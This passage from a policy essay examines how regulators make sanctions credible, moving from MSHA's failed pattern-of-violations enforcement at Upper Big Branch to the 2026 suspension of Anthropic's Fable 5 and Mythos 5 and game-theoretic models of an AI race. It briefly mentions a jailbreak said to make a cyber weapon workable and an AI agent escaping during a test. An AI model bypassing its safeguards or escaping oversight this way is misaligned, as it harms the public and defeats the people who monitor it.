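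The fines were small, and the company put off paying most of the money. MSHA cited 684 violations in the 18 months before the explosion and proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties, or about $1,900 per violation. During that time, the company paid about $240,000 for 353 violations. On the day of the explosion, it was contesting nearly $1.2 million in proposed penalties for another 366. It seems to have contested the larger penalties, which averaged more than $3,000, and paid the smaller ones, which averaged about $680.

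### A warning before the warning

MSHA needed a regulation to define a pattern of violations, and took nearly 13 years to write one. It proposed a version in 1980, withdrew it in 1985 after complaints that it was complex and vague, and adopted another in 1990. The 1990 regulation contained two limits that the Office of Inspector General could not find in the Mine Act. MSHA would warn an operator of a potential pattern and allow time to improve before issuing a notice, and it would count only final citations, not those the operator was still contesting.

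MSHA thought fairness required clear notice of such an extraordinary sanction, much as Ayres and Braithwaite want a regulator to give plenty of warning before each step. But the regulation put an extra warning before the notice in the Mine Act, which was already a warning because inspectors could close nothing under it until they found another serious violation.

The second warning was also easy to satisfy. An operator could avoid a notice by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30 percent or by reaching the national average. A 30 percent cut would have left Upper Big Branch's 2008 rate at 8.1, still almost a third above the average. An operator could also gain time by submitting an improvement plan. Some plans were a single page, and MSHA didn't check whether operators carried them out. This arrangement suited the shrewd firm in the earlier game, which violates until just before the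 top sanction and then complies.

Between 1990 and 2007, MSHA's district offices were supposed to screen every mine each year, but none issued a notice. Three fatal mine accidents in 2006 drew attention to the unused power, and MSHA began to screen mines by computer. The table shows what happened to the mines the program identified in five screenings between 2007 and 2009.

| Stage | Mines |
|---|---|
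| Program identified a potential pattern | 89 |
| Operator received a warning letter | 68 |
| District manager recommended a notice | 9 |
| MSHA issued a notice | 1 |
| MSHA enforced the notice | 0 |

Ten of the 21 mines that received no letter were left out because MSHA's managers, worried about the time needed to monitor each mine, had limited how many each office could select. Six of the nine mines recommended for a notice avoided its effects because the department's lawyers or the review commission had changed some of the citations.

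### Appeals as a brake on escalation

After the accidents of 2006, Congress and MSHA raised the penalties for breaking mine-safety rules, and the total MSHA proposed for coal mine operators rose from about $30 million in 2006 to more than $108 million in 2010. Operators responded by contesting a larger share of violations, up from 9 percent in 2006 to 31 percent of those cited in early 2010. The backlog of contested coal mine violations grew from 2,181 in January 2006 to 58,157 in April 2010. The district responsible for Upper Big Branch had nearly 20,000 of these and three officials to handle most of them.

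The operators had a second reason to appeal, because a contested citation did not count towards a pattern. One of MSHA's tests was whether an underground mine had more than 20 final citations for serious violations in two years. If inspectors cited a mine for 50 serious violations and the operator contested 30, only 20 would count and the mine would not exceed the threshold. The operator didn't have to win its appeals as long as they were still pending at the next screening.

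Some people had predicted this when MSHA wrote the regulation, but the agency kept the limit. Massey seems to have understood the advantage. According to the governor's panel, Massey's vice president for safety reportedly looked at a citation and told her staff, "Don't worry, we'll litigate it away."

The higher fines may have made the strongest power harder to use, because they gave operators more reason to appeal, and MSHA could not use a citation to escalate while its appeal was pending. MSHA's internal review found no evidence that the backlog affected how inspectors cited violations at Upper Big Branch, but concluded that the delay had impeded use of the pattern power.

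The backlog could have been avoided. In July 2010, Congress provided $18.2 million, about 5 percent of MSHA's annual budget, partly to reduce it, and later continued the funding. The department selected about 66,000 older contested violations to resolve, and by November 2011 about 15,000 were left. A legislature that raises fines could also pay for handling the extra appeals at the same time.

A regulator of frontier developers would have far fewer cases, but each developer could afford to contest every one. If only final decisions counted towards the next sanction, the developer would largely control how long each step took. In the earlier game, a delay of one period could make the threat fail.

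### The missing eight citations

MSHA's last screening before the explosion covered the two years to August 2009 and did not flag Upper Big Branch. A week after the explosion, an official discovered that the screening program had left out eight of the mine's citations. The Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010) explains that the program skipped certain final citations that the operator had neither contested nor paid. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that four of the eight concerned ventilation, which removes explosive gas from a mine.

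With those citations included, the mine would very likely have received another warning letter in October 2009. Solis argued that leaving them out made no difference to the disaster. After a letter, the company would have had 90 days to improve, and it cut its serious violations by nearly 65 percent between October and December even without one. That improvement would have been enough to avoid a notice.

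She was probably right about the outcome, but this is a reason to distrust the test. On 7 January 2010, just after that successful quarter, inspector Keith Stone found air flowing the wrong way in the mine's main escape route. A foreman said the problem had lasted at least three weeks and that the superintendent had told him not to worry about it.

Some of the mine's good results may also have come from concealment. MSHA's internal review found that the company gave its foremen advance notice of inspections so they could correct violations before the inspectors arrived underground. The company recorded hazards in its own production reports instead of in the official books, and it intimidated miners who might have reported them. It also failed to report many injuries. After correcting the figures, MSHA found the mine's 2009 injury rate was 76 percent higher than the company had reported.

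The program had other faults. The Office of Inspector General ran a corrected version on data from May 2010 and identified 21 mines. MSHA's version identified 17, missing five of the 21 and wrongly including one other.

### Orders for imminent danger

MSHA could stop dangerous work without the pattern power. A separate part of the Mine Act lets an inspector order miners out at once if a condition could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone before anyone can correct it. The inspector doesn't have to show an earlier violation, send a warning or wait for an appeal. Inspectors issued 360 of these imminent-danger orders at American coal mines in the 18 months before the explosion. Upper Big Branch received one in 2009 and none in 2010.

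Inspectors could also close an area after repeated unwarrantable failures, as Stone did on 7 January. He had been a federal inspector for less than a year, and the president of Performance Coal phoned him in the mine to object, but Stone did not give in. After lifting the order later that day, he found more air flowing the wrong way and ordered miners out of another part of the mine.

Both kinds of order end once the operator corrects the particular hazard. The pattern power deals with a mine that keeps producing new hazards, which was the problem at Upper Big Branch. Stanley Stewart, a miner, told Congress that when inspectors closed an area because of poor ventilation, managers "would fix it just good enough to get us to load coal again."

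An imminent-danger order also depends on an inspector recognising the danger in time. One inspector was in the mine on the day of the explosion, but he worked about four miles from where it started and left before it happened. Another had taken dust samples on 15 March to check whether the company had spread enough powdered limestone, which keeps coal dust from exploding. The laboratory finished testing them on 7 April, two days after the explosion, and MSHA used the results to issue a citation on 13 April.

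### What changed after the explosion

MSHA first used its full pattern power on 12 April 2011, a year and a week after the explosion, against one coal mine in Kentucky and another in West Virginia. By then it had set stricter targets for mines that received warning letters and had begun to check whether those mines were hiding injuries.

MSHA had also proposed removing both limits from the regulation. Safety+Health's *MSHA proposes tougher POV rule* describes a plan to end the warning letters, count citations that were not yet final, and publish the criteria so that operators could check their own records. The 2013 final rule removed both limits, so MSHA can now issue a notice without a warning, and an operator can't keep a citation out of the count just by contesting it.

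It is harder to tell how much safer this has made the worst mines. MSHA's internal review reported that mines receiving warning letters in 2010 had considerably reduced their violations and injuries. But eight of the ten mines that received no letter because numbers were limited also reduced their rates of serious violations, and Upper Big Branch improved in late 2009 without a letter. MSHA selects mines when their records are unusually bad, so many would probably look better a few months later anyway. A decline in chronic violators since 2013 would also be hard to interpret, because the American coal industry has shrunk and some of the worst mines may have closed.

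The programme still existed in May 2025, when MSHA (2025) asked for comments on the information it collects under the programme. In January 2026, the agency's head told a congressional committee that he would roll back or overhaul 19 mining regulations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Mine Safety Chief Commits to Regulatory Overhaul Plan* (2026). One proposed change would end district managers' discretion to approve the contents of a mine's ventilation plan. Managers used that authority at Upper Big Branch to reject 24 of the 75 ventilation plan changes they reviewed in the 18 months before the explosion.

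### A bad ladder, or one that nobody climbed?

After the disaster, senior officials blamed the design of the process. Main, then the head of MSHA, called it "fundamentally flawed" in *MSHA's 10-day Response to OIG's Alert Memorandum* (2010). Solis called it "badly broken" and wanted to scrap it, according to EHS Today's *Labor Inspector General* (2010). They had good reason, since the extra warning and the rule about final citations gave operators two easy ways to escape it. But MSHA had created both limits and kept them for two decades.

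The governor's panel put more blame on the people responsible for using the powers. WRTI (2012) reported that Davitt McAteer, a former head of MSHA who led the panel, described an overloaded system, an understaffed district office and weak leadership. George Fesak, who led MSHA's internal review, replied that Massey had caused the violations and that he didn't see how the agency had caused the explosion.

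McAteer's account fits the evidence better, because MSHA also failed to use powers that had no such limits. Since 2006, it had been able to fine mines up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations. It imposed such fines more than 125 times at coal mines in about five years, but never at Upper Big Branch. Eight violations there met the criteria for headquarters to consider one, but the district office did not forward them. The district also failed to open six warranted investigations into whether managers had knowingly broken the rules, because its investigators were busy helping with routine inspections. Experienced staff were scarce, partly because of earlier budget cuts, and the most experienced lead inspector at the mine had worked for MSHA for a little over four years.

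MSHA used the pattern power for the first two times while the 1990 regulation was still in force, which further supports this reading. A determined agency could escalate under that regulation, though with difficulty. But the regulation's design also gave a reluctant or overstretched agency many reasons to wait, so the 2013 rule was still worth having.

Using the power might not have prevented the explosion. If MSHA had followed the Mine Act without adding rules of its own, it could perhaps have issued a notice in October 2009. Inspectors kept finding about five serious violations in every 100 hours over the next six months, so the mine would probably not have passed a clean inspection, and each new violation would have closed the affected area. The lost production might have persuaded Massey to repair the ventilation properly. However, inspectors had overlooked coal dust that had built up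 near where the explosion began, and on their last full inspection they had not visited some of the tunnels through which it spread, so they might have closed other parts of the mine repeatedly while the most dangerous part stayed open.

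## Would governments impose severe sanctions on AI developers they depend on?

The US Mine Safety and Health Administration could have closed more of the Upper Big Branch coal mine without hurting many people outside the company. A government that closed a frontier AI developer might lose software its own officials use, anger millions of customers and give up tax revenue. The developer would know this and might conclude that a threat to close it was a bluff.

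Game theorists call a threat credible if whoever made it would still want to carry it out when the time comes. A legislature may sincerely intend to revoke the licence of any developer that releases a dangerous model. Once a company has released one, however, revoking its licence would cause further harm. The regulator may accept that harm to end the danger or protect its reputation, but it will back down if the harm is too great. A company that expects the regulator to back down has little reason to fear the most severe sanction.

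### How sure the company has to be

The game between regulator and firm assumed that the top sanction always arrives. Suppose instead that the firm expects the regulator to impose it with probability p after k periods, and otherwise to do nothing. With g as the firm's gain per period and L as its loss per period under the sanction, as before, complying is at least as good as violating when

p ≥ g / [δᵏ(g + L)].

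With the earlier figures (g = 1, δ = 0.9 and a ladder of ten periods), a firm facing a sanction that costs it 2 per period complies only if it is at least 96 percent sure that the government will impose it. If the sanction costs 20 per period, the firm needs to be only 14 percent sure.

A government could therefore deter this firm with a severe sanction that it would impose only one time in seven. But a harsher sanction usually harms the government more too, so the probability of imposing it (p) tends to fall as the firm's loss (L) rises. A mild sanction that officials would almost certainly impose deters better than a harsh one that they almost certainly would not. Speed also helps. If the mild sanction arrives after two periods instead of ten, the firm needs to be only 41 percent sure of it to be deterred.

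### What prosecutors learned from Arthur Andersen

In March 2002, American prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, with obstructing justice by shredding documents about its client Enron. The firm had already paid a $7 million civil penalty in 2001 over its audits of another company, Waste Management. Clients began to leave before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies, because the rules barred convicted firms from doing so. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury incorrect instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

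That year, prosecutors caught KPMG, another of the big accounting firms, selling fraudulent tax shelters. The threat to destroy KPMG was less credible because one big firm had already been destroyed, and convicting KPMG might have left only three large firms to audit the world's biggest companies. KPMG instead paid $456 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps its promises.

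The British bank HSBC received similar treatment in December 2012. It admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million, and paid about $1.9 billion, roughly five weeks of its pre-tax profit that year. Republican staff of a congressional committee reported in 2016 that specialist prosecutors had recommended charging the bank, but senior officials overruled them because they feared a global financial disaster.

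The fear that a conviction will destroy a company may have been exaggerated. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. However, prosecutors may have charged only companies they expected to survive.

Research on the settlements is not very encouraging. Brandon Garrett, who compiled a large database of them, found in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) that prosecutors charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases they settled this way with companies between 2001 and 2014. In 2021, Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that between 10 and 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. Repeat settlements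 don't prove that settlements fail to deter, since a huge company has more employees who might break the law, but the threat of prosecution clearly had not reformed every company.

In 2014, prosecutors obtained guilty pleas from two large banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, after consulting the regulators who could have revoked the banks' American licences. Both banks kept their licences. Prosecutors had made conviction a credible threat by removing the risk that had made it so frightening, the loss of a licence.

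### Why a frontier developer is costly to punish

Armed forces and government agencies use AI models, and may find it hard to replace one at short notice. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports on a federal appeals court's September 2026 ruling in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The majority took seriously the risk that an AI model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The court was discussing restrictions that Anthropic had built into its models, but a department with this worry would also object if a safety regulator wanted to suspend a model it used.

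Customers would object too. Businesses build models into their products and internal systems, so a suspension can interrupt work at companies that have done nothing wrong.

California depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI. In its coverage of the state's lawsuit, the Los Angeles Times cited an August report that put AI-related venture capital in California at $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to the two companies. The newspaper described this total as about 90 percent of all American venture capital, but also as three times as much as every other state combined, which would be 75 percent. The investment helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus.

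Rivalry with China gives the federal government another reason to avoid severe sanctions. Officials who believe that the United States must stay ahead will hesitate to stop a leading American developer, and the developer can cite that rivalry whenever they threaten to stop it.

A government that depends on the AI industry but has several suppliers can still punish one and buy from the others, as the Pentagon did in 2026. The threat of punishment becomes less credible if one developer pulls far ahead or if every developer has broken the same rule.

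### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. Fable was the public version of a model, with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available to a limited group. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

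The department used export control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public notice. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the department applied it to foreigners from every country.

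The order's legal basis was doubtful. For years, the department had held that using software over the internet is not an export, because the user never receives the software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the same reasoning applies to someone who types a question and receives an answer, because they never see the model's weights. A customer sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

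Officials said they had acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, who said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon workable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls after Anthropic refused. If this account is accurate, the government began with a request, at the bottom of the pyramid, and then went straight to a sanction near the top.

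In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details and that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It also pointed out that American and British authorities had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

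On 26 June, the department let some trusted organisations use Mythos again. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models, ending an 18-day suspension, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

The episode is strong evidence that governments will sometimes act severely. The government quickly stopped Anthropic's best models, even though the company had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. At the monthly risk assumed for Marlow's model, three days on sale create a risk of about 0.01 percent, compared with 1.5 percent over Marlow's fifteen months.

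The suspension was also less disruptive than closing the company would have been, because Anthropic's older models stayed available and few customers could have come to depend on Fable in three days.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, which threatened its business with military contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

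Two courts then reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt that the company meant well, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the government opposed the request.

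The Pentagon may have had a legitimate reason to avoid a supplier that limited how it could use a product. But Anthropic lost business because it refused to remove restrictions it considered necessary for safety, not because it had broken a safety rule. Other developers could reasonably conclude that insisting on such restrictions is risky.

### The White House accord and pressure on Europe

By September, the same administration was promising restraint. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's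 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how auditors should test models. It resembles self-regulation, the lowest level of Ayres and Braithwaite's second pyramid, but they expected self-regulation to work because the industry would fear stricter rules. The accord leaves room for later legislation, but that threat is weak because the president has promised not to restrain the industry.

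American pressure could also make European sanctions less likely. Europe relies heavily on American software, and its recent fines on American technology companies irked Trump, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. After the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, he threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. That December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed Europe's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.

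The Commission kept enforcing its rules. In the last week of July 2026, it fined large technology companies billions of euros, and it was adding 38 people to the AI Office. It may have started cautiously with OpenAI and Anthropic more because its powers were new and the law was uncertain than because it feared Washington. A decision to withdraw a leading American model would test its independence much more.

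### What a company would learn

A severe sanction gives a company a reason to obey a rule only if obeying makes the sanction less likely. Suppose that losing a model would cost a developer $100 billion. If a government imposes this loss on 20 percent of violators and 15 percent of companies that comply, violating adds 5 percentage points of risk, or $5 billion of expected loss. If another government imposes it on 10 percent of violators and 1 percent of companies that comply, violating adds $9 billion of expected loss, even though that government punishes violators half as often.

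The United States looked more like the first government in 2026. Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Fable. No similar order became public after the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. The reason may be innocent, since export controls suit a model on sale better than an agent that escapes during a test. Still, it is hard to see what rule a developer could have followed to avoid the June suspension.

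Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the government already had a centre that tested advanced models before release, but no published standard for which test results would lead to which restrictions. He also takes seriously the case for acting before the evidence is complete, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. A government could address both concerns by publishing a cautious standard and applying it to everyone.

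The suspension did influence behaviour. On 26 June, another developer said it had shown its new models to the government before launch and would release them first to a small group, at the government's request. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Companies may have learned to consult the administration before a launch, which could improve safety if officials judge the models on their merits. But they could also learn that they need to stay on good terms with the president.

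### Making the threat more credible

A regulator could choose sanctions that spare existing users. It could forbid a developer to release new models, train larger ones or accept new customers, while letting it keep running models with a good safety record. The Federal Reserve imposed a similar sanction on the bank Wells Fargo in 2018, barring it from growing beyond its existing size after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Depositors kept their accounts, so the Federal Reserve could keep the limit in place until 2025. A regulator could also bar the responsible executives from the industry, which would affect customers very little. However, a regulator can't spare the users of a model that is itself dangerous, because it has to take that model away from them.

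A legislature could instead require the regulator to act when certain facts are established, as American law does with banks that run short of capital. Officials would then have less room to spare a company because it was important, or to punish one because the president disliked it. But the executive may still decline to enforce the law. In 2024, Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to about 170 million users. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He extended the delay several times while the parties negotiated a sale.

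Congress could make a duty harder to ignore by letting outsiders sue a regulator that fails to act, as it has done in some environmental laws. Officials might still avoid the duty by never making the finding that triggers it. Managers at the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) left their strongest power unused, without breaking the law, by limiting how many mines each office could consider for a notice.

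Several independent enforcers would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly government. If three authorities each had a 30 percent chance of acting against a violator, the chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. California's lawsuit suggests this can work, since the state sued a company it profits from while the federal government was promoting self-policing. But the federal government can weaken other enforcers. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his pressure on Brussels could make the Commission less likely to act when Washington doesn't.

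More enforcers also create more chances for a mistaken or political sanction. If each of the three had a 1 percent chance of wrongly punishing a compliant developer, the combined risk would be about 3 percent, but at 10 percent each, it would be 27 percent. The Pentagon's use of two laws had a similar effect on Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of two cases to put contractors who use the company's models at risk.

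## Can sanctions deter a developer that expects to win a race?

A government willing to punish a leading AI developer still needs a sanction that outweighs what the company gains by breaking the rules. If the company's managers believe they are racing for an enormous prize, skipping a test may be worth much more to them than the money it saves, because a few weeks could decide who finishes first. Fines based on current sales are a poor deterrent when the expected prize is so large. Sanctions that delay the company could work better if they take effect before the race ends.

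### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

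A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and doesn't mind who wins when e is 0.

A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Its choice depends on how much skill varies between teams. In the model, each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much that cutting precautions seldom changes the winner. If μ is close to 0, a little extra risk decides the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

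If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or complete safety if that fraction is more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose s = 0.4 and face a 60 percent chance of disaster. Each team is less likely to win a crowded race, so it gives less weight to the danger of winning with an unsafe AI.

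The table applies the paper's formulas to the same values of μ and e.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

This race generally becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader takes risks to stay ahead when it knows a rival is close. There are exceptions, and adding teams can even make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. But the general result conflicts with what regulators usually want, which is for companies to disclose more.

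### What a sanction has to outweigh

The model has no regulator, but we can add one. Let V be the value a company puts on winning, and let a be the amount by which a violation raises its chance of winning. If the regulator imposes a sanction with probability p, and the sanction costs the company S, the company has a financial reason to comply when

p × S > a × V.

Imagine a company with annual turnover of $60 billion that values winning at $2 trillion. If skipping its safety tests raises its chance of winning by five percentage points, the violation is worth 0.05 × $2 trillion, or $100 billion. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, the European maximum, would be $1.8 billion. Even if the company were certain to pay it, the fine would cancel less than 2 percent of the gain.

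The same fine could deter violations that raise the company's chance of winning by less than 0.09 percentage points, because it outweighs what the company would gain from them. Filing a report late may well be one such violation. But the duties that matter most for preventing a catastrophe are probably also the ones that slow a developer down most.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the danger of a catastrophe may not be enough to restrain a company that expects to win, absent any sanction. In its model, if the winner's advantage is large enough, competitors race however bad the shared disaster would be. If a company expects a rival to take the same risk anyway, holding back means giving up its chance of winning while avoiding little of the danger.

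### Taking away time instead of money

Suppose the regulator instead halts the company's development for long enough to cut its chance of winning by ten percentage points, and does this to half of violators. The expected cost is 0.5 × 0.10 × $2 trillion, or $100 billion, which equals the gain from the violation. Compliance would become the better choice if the halt were slightly longer or the regulator halted slightly more violators.

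If the company decides that the prize is really worth $4 trillion, the violation becomes worth $200 billion. The expected cost of the halt also rises to $200 billion, but the fine is still $1.8 billion. Writing h for the chance of winning that the company loses through the halt, the condition becomes

p × h > a.

The length of halt needed to deter a violation does not depend on the value of winning. This helps a regulator considerably, because nobody knows what winning would be worth, and the company's own estimate may be inflated. The regulator needs to estimate only how much time the violation saved. If skipping a test saved six weeks and the regulator catches half of such violations, a halt that sets the company back by more than twelve weeks should remove the incentive.

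A halt has to stop the right work, however. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that delaying one pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) by six weeks while other research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more. He expects a longer delay from a waiting period during which a company can't use a new model to help build its successors. If every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, he estimates that AI would take over all AI research about two months later than otherwise. These are median estimates from a forecasting model, with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a regulator could impose a long halt that barely delays the company.

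A ban on selling a new model has a similar weakness, because the company's researchers can keep using the model. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI, said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public but that research itself was unlikely to slow. If he is right, a developer might see a sales ban as little more than lost revenue.

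How much a delay hurts a company also depends on its rivals. Losing three months may decide the race between two companies that are level, but matter little to one that is a year ahead. Because a halt works by helping the violator's rivals, it could put a less careful company in front. A regulator would have to hold those rivals to the same rules, or it might deter one violation and make the next one more dangerous.

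### If the winner is beyond punishment

A developer might win a decisive advantage, a lead in AI so large that neither rivals nor governments could effectively oppose it. No fine or prison sentence would then deter it, because nobody could impose one. The regulator might still punish the losers, but a threat that applies only to losers makes winning more attractive. So the regulator can rely only on sanctions that it imposes before anyone wins.

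Slow enforcement deters much less if the race may end before the penalty arrives. Suppose the race has a 5 percent chance of ending each month. The regulator in the Marlow example took about fifteen months to suspend the company's licence, and the chance that the race would still be going by then is only 46 percent (0.95¹⁵). If the regulator also halts only half of violators, it stops 23 percent of them in time. A halt would then have to lower the company's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points to outweigh a five-point gain from the violation. If the regulator acted within two months, a reduction of about 11 points would be enough. A company that expected to win within a year could ignore the fifteen-month process.

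### How large is the prize?

This argument depends on managers believing that first place is worth trillions of dollars. They may not believe it, or they may be wrong. If several companies end up with similar models, customers will get much of the benefit through competition, and the winner's sales will rise only temporarily. Suppose first place brings in an extra $5 billion before a rival catches up. A violation that raises the chance of winning by five percentage points is then worth $250 million, and a $1.8 billion fine that is certain to be imposed is more than enough to deter it.

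Recent experience gives some support to this view. The lead has changed hands often, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released or announced leading models in September 2026. But this pattern may not last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026 because models increasingly help to build their successors. If the best model speeds up its owner's research, a small lead could grow instead of disappearing.

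Companies could also agree in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to cover such agreements. In the original model, sharing would resemble lower enmity (e), since a losing team still gets something. When nobody knows anyone's skill, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster in the five-team race from 60 percent to 20 percent. A developer that believes it is about to win has the least reason to sign, so companies would probably have to make the agreement early.

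Many experts think that competition is dangerous even if no winner takes everything. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they saw a 16.6 percent chance that competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, the average fell to 10 percent or less. These estimates are opinions, but the experts evidently thought that governments and companies could reduce the pressure to race.

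### Developers that would slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Each company continues regardless of what its rival does if the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if the other stops. The companies then have a coordination problem, which is easier to solve than a conflict of interest because neither wants to race.

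Their second model is more precise about when this happens. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each company can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, compared with a top speed of 1 for the companies. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Racing ahead of safety research creates a hazard, which is the rate at which disaster would arrive. The outcome depends on two thresholds for that hazard:

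- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a slower pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or pacing.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unrestrained racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would earn more if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone.

A sanction could achieve the most here. If a regulator reliably halted whichever company broke the speed limit, each company would have reason to expect the other to obey. Once both were pacing, neither would gain much by cheating, so the regulator would seldom have to act. But below the first threshold, a company would gain by racing even if it were sure its rival would obey, and the sanction would have to outweigh that gain for as long as the limit lasted.

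In the model, the companies can also enforce pacing themselves, by each threatening to race forever if the other races. But carrying out this threat would bring the disaster closer. A regulator can instead order a halt, which punishes the company that cheats without starting a race.

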